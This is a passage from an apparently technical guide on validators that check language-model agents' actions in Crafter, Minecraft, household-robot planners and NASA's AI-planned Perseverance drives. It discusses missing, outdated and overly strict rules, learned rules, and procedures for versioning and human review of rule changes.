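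The second study provides stronger evidence for enforcement. In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) had language models write scripts for several characters in a simulated world built on the game Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. A script counted as a success only if the simulator could run it from beginning to end. Each action depends on what has happened before. For example, a seated character has to stand up before sitting anywhere else.

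In the first system, GPT-5 worked through six stages, with the relevant rules in the prompt at each stage. One of the prompts contained about 3,800 lines of rules, examples and data about the world. GPT-5 attempted 50 stories and finished 45 scripts, and the simulator could run none of them. In 21 of the 45, a character sat down twice without getting up in between. Eight used a slightly wrong name, such as "LookAtWatch" for "LookAtTheWatch". In five, a character put down something it had never picked up. Some of these scripts broke rules that the prompt stated word for word.

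The second system put the rules into more than 30 software tools instead of the prompt, and the model had to use these tools to build the script. After each choice, a program updated the state of the world and offered only the actions that were now possible. If the model chose any other action, the program rejected it and returned the reason. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrote 25 scripts this way, and 20 ran. The other five contained no rule violations but crashed or stalled in the simulator.

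Cudlenco and colleagues attribute the difference to where the rules are. That is probably the main reason, but the two systems also differed in other ways. The second could explore the world before planning and revise a step as soon as the program rejected it. In the first, GPT-5 got another try only after technical errors or badly formed output. A cleaner test would have given GPT-5 the same tools, or given Claude Haiku 4.5 the same prompts. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow long lists of rules more reliably.

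The rule against sitting down twice is easy to understand, but GPT-5 broke it because it lost track of the state while writing a long script. Repeating the rule in the prompt does not restore that information. The tools succeeded partly because a program recorded who was sitting where. For a thirsty Crafter character, the equivalent is a validator that counts the steps since the last drink, rather than a prompt line reminding the policy to drink.

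Builders can also put the survival rules in the policy's prompt so that it proposes fewer actions the validator has to reject.

### A check before driving on Mars

The best-known case of checking a language model's plan for a physical robot is NASA's Perseverance rover. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked with Anthropic to have Claude plan two drives for the rover in December 2025, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Claude used the same images and data as human planners to choose a series of waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts its next set of instructions.

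A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach the Perseverance rover on Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If the rover got into trouble, engineers would find out twenty minutes later, and their reply would take as long again. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the second drive lasted two and a half hours, so a person on Earth could not have approved each movement, and the engineers had to check the whole plan before sending it.

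Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary of NASA's announcement, describes how engineers checked the route Claude planned. They reviewed it and made minor edits. They then ran the plan in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables before converting the commands into the rover's language. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

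This arrangement has the same basic structure as a survival validator, except that engineers used a simulation and their own judgment to check a complete plan instead of one action at a time. The two drives show that a language model can be used within a careful procedure of this kind, but they don't show how much the check contributed. Measuring that would require sending a rover worth billions of dollars across a field of rocks on an unchecked plan, a risk nobody would take. Two drives are also too few to estimate how often the simulation would catch a dangerous route, even if both went perfectly.

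## When rules are wrong or missing, and how to repair them

A validator can pass every test and still fail later, because the tests cover only the dangers its builder knew about and the conditions at the time. Rules can be missing, out of date, too narrow to catch a harmful combination of steps, or too strict. Most of these faults leave traces in the agent's records, but a rule that is too strict may leave none.

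### A danger that no rule covers

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters Crafter so that an agent can't rely on common sense. Lava may be harmless, trees may grow beside sand, and cows may attack. A program checks that every achievement is still possible in each world.

Suppose a builder moves the Crafter validator to a world where the only change is that cows shoot arrows. The character has two health points and no food, and the policy proposes walking towards a cow four cells to the east. The threat rule lists only zombies and skeletons, and neither is in view. The food check passes because the cow is close, and the danger ranking puts hunger as the most urgent need, which supports the move. If a cow's arrow does as much damage as a skeleton's, a single hit will kill the character.

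All the old tests still pass. The cases about water, lava, zombies and sleep are unaffected because they contain no hostile cows. The case "hungry character, cow nearby, walk towards it: accept" also passes, although "accept" is no longer the correct verdict. A builder who keeps the correct answers in a file will miss this fault, but can find it by playing each case out in the current game and seeing characters die after an accepted move.

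During play, a missing rule often shows first as an injury that the existing rules did not predict. The validator can look for such injuries after every step:

```
def unexplained_injury(before, after):
    loss = before.health - after.health
    return loss > largest_known_loss(before)
```

If the character loses two health points with no zombie or skeleton in range, something else must have hurt it, and an alarm can alert the builder to a possible missing rule. The character can survive four arrows at full health, so the alarm can come well before a death. It is useless against a danger like lava, which kills at first contact. An alarm may also mean that the detector missed a zombie, so the builder should look at the saved picture before writing a new rule.

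To confirm the cause, the builder can run paired games as before, with the cow present in only one game of each pair. In the meantime, the builder can add a rule that treats cows like skeletons. Because cows are the character's main food, the rule needs an exception for when the character would otherwise starve.

### A rule the world has outgrown

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2025) changed Minecraft's crafting recipes, removing some requirements and adding others, and tested which agents could still obtain diamonds. Their agent, ADAM, learns the requirements from scratch. They replaced the names of its actions with letters so that the language model behind it, GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't simply recall how Minecraft works.

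ADAM tries an action several times and records which items it used up and which it gained. From these records the language model guesses what the action requires. The program then tests the guess by starting new games in which the agent has all the suspected items except one. If the product appears even once, the program crosses the missing item off the list of requirements; otherwise it keeps it. In the ordinary game, for example, the model might guess that making planks takes a log and a crafting table. The agent gets no planks without the log but still gets them without the table, so the program keeps the log and crosses off the table.

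The main comparison was with Voyager, an agent that relies on its language model's prior knowledge of Minecraft. Each agent had two versions, with three runs per version and at most 200 steps per run.

| Agent | Iron tool, ordinary game | Diamond, ordinary game | Iron tool, altered game | Diamond, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| ADAM | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

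In the altered game, Voyager never got further than raw iron. Three other agents also failed to make an iron tool, but they had failed in the ordinary game too, so only Voyager's results show that outdated knowledge can hurt an agent's performance.

Part of that damage may have come from Voyager's error messages. When a craft fails, Voyager receives a message listing the missing ingredients, and Yu and Lu kept these messages in the altered game even though they might no longer match the recipes. A validator with outdated rules could do the same harm by blocking a good action, giving a false reason, and sending the policy to collect something useless.

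If a rule requires fewer ingredients than the recipe now takes, the validator accepts commands that fail, and the failures appear in the log. An outdated rule that requires too many ingredients is harder to notice, because the agent gathers more than it needs and every craft succeeds, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

#### Repairing rules by counting failures

ADAM can start a test with any items it has already discovered, which most agents can't do. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents XENON, an agent for the same game that learns only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. This makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent that fails to get an iron ingot may have the wrong ingredients or may have tried to mine the ingot instead of smelting it.

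XENON counts the successes *S* and failures *F* of each action for each item. It rules an action out when *F* ≥ *S* + 2. Once it has ruled out mining, crafting and smelting for the same item, it treats the ingredient list as wrong, takes a new list from items with similar names that the agent has already obtained, clears the counts and starts again. If an item still can't be obtained after several revisions, XENON treats it as a possible hallucination by the language model and stops requiring it for anything else. When the agent does obtain an item, the ingredients it used replace the old list.

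Lee and colleagues changed the ingredients and the valid actions in a text version of Minecraft where every valid command works. After 3,000 steps, they measured the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent had learned exactly.

| Who corrects the ingredients | Who corrects the actions | Ordinary rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | Language model | 0.93 | 0.12 |
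| Language model | XENON | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The language model often repeated its original mistake even after the failure was described in its prompt. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably do better. The counting method also worked less well when the agent's movements were unreliable. In a visual version of the game, it learned only about 60% of the requirements. XENON reached 79% of its goals there when given the correct requirements, compared with 54% when it used those it had learned.

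Counting successes and failures suits recipes because a failed craft wastes only a few steps. When XENON clears its counts, it also starts retrying actions it had ruled out, which for lava would mean walking in again. A validator also can't update the counts for an action it blocks, because the action never runs.

It is safer to record which version of the world each rule describes and to recheck the rules whenever the version changes. In Crafter, the builder can repeat the paired experiments on thirst and hunger and compare the new figures with those in the rule file before any agent plays.

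### Steps that are harmful only together

Suppose the character is camping beside a pond one cell wide, the only water it has found. When it tries to sleep, the AgentSpec-style rule from earlier places a stone on any open side. If that rule counts only stone as a barrier, it covers the pond. Zombies can't cross water, so the stone adds no protection. Picking up the stone leaves bare ground, so the water is gone for good. The character sleeps safely but wakes up thirsty, with no known source of water.

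If every accepted step really left the agent in a recoverable state, no series of accepted steps could strand it. Combinations become dangerous when the rules leave out something that an earlier step changed. Here the rules allow both placing a stone and sleeping in a closed shelter, but the description of placing a stone includes only the loss of the stone, not the water it covers. Once the builder adds that effect, the reachability check can reject placing the stone.

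A fault of this kind appears in the log as a death in which the validator applied every rule correctly. The builder can work backwards to the last moment when the character could still have survived, and find which effect at the next step the rules left out.

#### A planner that checks combinations

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes RuleGraph, a planner for household robots. Before the robot moves, RuleGraph looks for parts of the user's instruction that are acceptable alone but dangerous together. It starts from six general principles, such as never creating a fire or other hazard, which a language model turns into rules for the objects in the room. The model also splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. If some parts form a dangerous combination, it removes as few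 of them as it can to break the combination, or all of them if it can't tell which to remove.

The planner then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule. Ordinary code checks the preconditions, and a language model judges whether the plan obeys the rule. The model never receives the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe, so a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict. The planner combines the plans two at a time and checks each new plan against all the rules for the plans that went into it, because joining two safe plans can produce an unsafe one.

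Taheri and colleagues tested this on 97 long instructions, most of which combined one harmful request with harmless ones. They compared it with two earlier defences. RoboGuard has a language model write temporal-logic rules for the scene, and SafePlan screens the instruction before planning. Every method used GPT-4o. "Correct" in the table means the robot did everything legitimate and nothing harmful, or refused a wholly harmful request.

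| Method | Harmful | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| One plan, judged as a whole | 14 | 18 | 65 |
| RoboGuard | 9 | 16 | 72 |
| SafePlan | 5 | 19 | 73 |
| RuleGraph with all rules in one step | 2 | 65 | 30 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 | 16 |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions. With no failures in 97 cases, the true rate of harmful plans could still be about 3%. Handling the rules separately clearly helped the robot finish its tasks, but the difference between two harmful plans and none could be chance. The results don't show how many of the 97 dangers came from combinations rather than a single bad request, so they are weaker evidence about combinations than the design suggests.

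In one of RoboGuard's mistakes, the danger was an oven left on with its door open, and the language model wrote a rule that forbade switching the oven off. The program enforced the rule as written and accepted the dangerous plan. A single labelled test case, with the oven on and "switch it off" as the proposed action, would have exposed the error.

### A rule that is too cautious

SafePlan allowed only five harmful plans in that test, but in 73 other cases the robot avoided harm without doing everything it should have. A survival validator can fail in the same way. Suppose a Crafter rule forbids the character from coming within five cells of lava. Lava and diamonds both occur in the mountains, so the character lives a long time but never finds a diamond.

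The builder can see this in long games with few achievements, or in one rule that causes most of the rejections. The false-block tests described earlier can then show whether those rejections were necessary. Without such tests, the error can last indefinitely. For example, if the character moved to a Mars world where lava is harmless, a strict lava rule would still keep it from touching lava. Its records would contain nothing to contradict the rule, and the lack of lava deaths would look like proof that the rule works.

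Evidence against a strict rule must therefore come from outside the agent's normal play. In a simulator, the builder can try out rejected actions, as in the log-only tests. With a real robot, the builder can test them on a cheap machine or relax the rule in small steps, for example by letting the battery fall to 28% when the rule says 30%.

Narrowing a rule is usually better than deleting it. The danger of lava in Crafter is stepping onto it, so the rule needs to cover only moves into a lava cell or into a dark cell that might contain lava. If moves are less exact, as with a robot near a staircase, the rule needs a safety margin that matches the measured error.

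### Rules that programs learn

A builder who often has to repair rules may prefer to have a program write them. Three systems show what such programs can learn and what a person still has to do.

*SAGE* uses hand-written rules in its household gate, but it also tests whether a program can learn them from records of states, actions and outcomes. The program inferred each action's preconditions by finding the conditions that always held when the action succeeded. It recovered 14 of the 16 hand-written rules in the original simulated home and 13 of 16 in houses it had not seen. On held-out data from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the learned rules scored 0.89.

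The researchers also deleted rules at random and found that the gate got worse only gradually. That result is reassuring in a kitchen, where one missing rule makes a few more commands fail, but it would be misleading for survival. A Crafter validator without its lava rule would still classify almost every action correctly, but the character could die on its first trip to the mountains.

#### WALL-E 2.0

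*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict whether each action will succeed, and compares the predictions with what happens. The model then proposes rules from these records, such as "making something fails if no table is nearby", and translates them into Python. When a rule contradicts the model's prediction, the rule overrides it.

The program keeps only rules that correct the model's wrong predictions. It first picks the rule that corrects the most, then the one that corrects the most of those left, and continues until no remaining rule corrects any more. In tests on the Mars worlds, this left six rules and an average reward of 6.7, compared with 3.6 for the language model without rules. When the researchers skipped the selection, the reward fell to 1.5, because some of the rules were wrong or contradicted each other.

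These rules cover whether a step succeeds or fails, but a successful step can still be fatal. One of the Mars worlds contained cows that shoot arrows. The agent earned a high average reward there, 13.8, but its results varied widely. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to games that began near a large group of cows, where few characters survived. Walking up to a cow counts as a success, so the program had no failed prediction from which to learn a rule against it.

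Selecting rules this way would also put the agent's survival at risk. A rule that prevents one rare death corrects very few predictions, so it would be among the first removed if the builder limited the number of rules. If the language model already predicted that lava kills, the program would drop the lava rule as unnecessary, and the agent would depend on the model making that prediction every time.

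#### OneLife

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, set a harder problem: learn the laws of a Crafter-like world from a single game, with no rewards or goals. Their program, OneLife, has a language model explain every change it observes with a small piece of code that contains a precondition and an effect. An effect can be a probability. The program then gives each law a weight *θ* and combines the laws that apply:

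P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^*θ*₁ × P₂(outcome)^*θ*₂ × …

Suppose a zombie can go only left or right, and one law gives left a probability of 0.8. With a weight of 1, the prediction is 80% left. With a weight of 2, it becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With a weight of zero, it is 50%, so the law has no influence. The program sets the weights to best fit what happened, which pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero.

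OneLife predicted the game better than the best earlier system in 16 of 23 test scenarios, but it is still far from accurate. When Khan and colleagues gave it the true next state and six to ten impossible ones, it rated the true state most likely only 18.7% of the time. In a test with two zombies and a weakened character, it correctly ranked making a sword above fighting at once, but it predicted a score of 1.67 for fighting at once when the real score was 1.0. A validator with the same bias would let the character start fights it should avoid.

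Some of the laws printed in the paper are wrong when checked against Hafner's code. The law for making a stone pickaxe lists the wood and stone but leaves out the table, perhaps because the agent had always stood near one. The law for recovering health sets the maximum at 20 instead of nine, and adds a point on nearly every waking step instead of one in 26. The weights may have reduced this law's influence, but a validator that applied it literally would treat a wounded character as fit to fight again within seconds.

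A reviewer can find such errors quickly because the laws are short and readable. At present, the most practical way to use learned rules is to have a program suggest them, particularly preconditions, and have a person check them against a manual or an experiment before they control anything. Rules about death should start from what people already know.

### Why lessons about death are expensive

A death ends the game, and the agent learns nothing about the dangers it would have met later. Khan and colleagues couldn't explore at random because a character that acts at random dies before it has seen much of the world. Instead, they used a language model to explore and gave it a general description of survival games, including that there may be hostile creatures.

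Simple counting also fails because most dangers don't kill every time. Suppose an action is fatal on one attempt in 20. XENON's rule would ban it only if deaths outnumbered safe attempts by two, and the chance of that ever happening is about 0.3%. In nearly every case, the program would keep treating the action as valid while characters kept dying. ADAM's test has the same weakness. One success without a crafting table proves that the table is unnecessary, but surviving one night in the open doesn't prove that shelter is unnecessary.

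A builder with a good simulator should collect examples of deaths there, where they do no damage. With a real robot, each death may destroy the machine, so near misses are a better source. A builder can learn almost the same thing from a robot that gets back to its charger with 1% of its battery left as from one that doesn't get back.

### Loosening a rule needs more evidence than tightening it

Suppose a false block wastes one step and a death is as bad as 1,000 wasted steps. A rule is then worth keeping if the action it blocks kills more than once in 1,000 attempts. If an action has killed one character in 50 attempts, the builder can be 95% confident that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, and can add a rule. The builder needs about 3,000 attempts without a death to be equally confident that the risk is below that level, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.

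The attempts also have to resemble the cases that the rule covers. Three thousand safe crossings of a plain in daylight are little evidence that crossing it at night is safe. If the policy chooses when to make the attempts, it may pick the easy cases. A program that loosens rules after a run of successes would then remove protection where the danger is greatest.

A rule that is too strict rejects actions, and a builder can examine and reverse those rejections, but a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until something dies. A program can therefore be allowed to tighten rules by itself, within limits, while a person should approve any loosening.

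Automatic tightening still needs tests, because a new rule can create a deadlock or forbid the only way out of danger, as the rule requiring water after every action did. The program should run the deadlock tests before it activates a rule, and the rule should lapse after a fixed period unless somebody confirms it.

LogicGuard and RuleGraph both loosen rules automatically. LogicGuard drops rules that fire too often, while RuleGraph removes any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. If RuleGraph's language model wrongly labels a dangerous request as legitimate, it can remove the rule that would have blocked that request. A survival validator should instead keep the rule and report the conflict.

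### Versioning, reviewing and retiring rules

Each rule needs a record that lets a stranger judge whether it still applies. For the cow rule it might read:

```
rule:         avoid_cows_in_line_of_fire
version:      2
protects:     health
cause:        cows shoot arrows, 2 points each
evidence:     1 death, 20 paired games
tested_on:    game version 7
if_unknown:   assume the cow can shoot
exception:    character would starve first
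approved_by:  (name)
review:       at next game version
```

The following procedure then covers a rule from its first draft to its removal:

1. **Give every release a number.** The rules, their tests and the code that applies them share one version number, and the validator writes that number next to each verdict in the log. After a death, the builder can then see exactly which rules were in force.
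2. **Write the test before the repair.** The builder adds a case that the current rules get wrong, confirms that it fails, changes the rule, and runs every old case again. If an old case now fails, a person has to decide whether the new rule or the old answer is wrong.
3. **Get a second person to review it.** The reviewer checks the cause as well as the code. For a change that loosens a rule, the record must include the number of trials, the conditions in which they took place, and the highest death rate they leave possible.
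4. **Release it gradually.** A looser rule runs in log-only mode beside the old one, which stays in force, and then in a few games. An urgent new block can start at once with an expiry date. The previous version stays ready in case the change causes trouble.
5. **Review after changes as well as on fixed dates.** A new version of the world, a new policy, a new sensor or an unexplained injury should each prompt a review. So should a rule that suddenly fires much more or much less than before.
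6. **Retire a rule only when its reason has gone.** Either the danger no longer exists, which the builder has to confirm by experiment, or another rule covers every case. A long time without a rejection is not enough. After retirement, the builder keeps the rule's test cases and plays them out in each new version of the world, so that they fail if the danger comes back.
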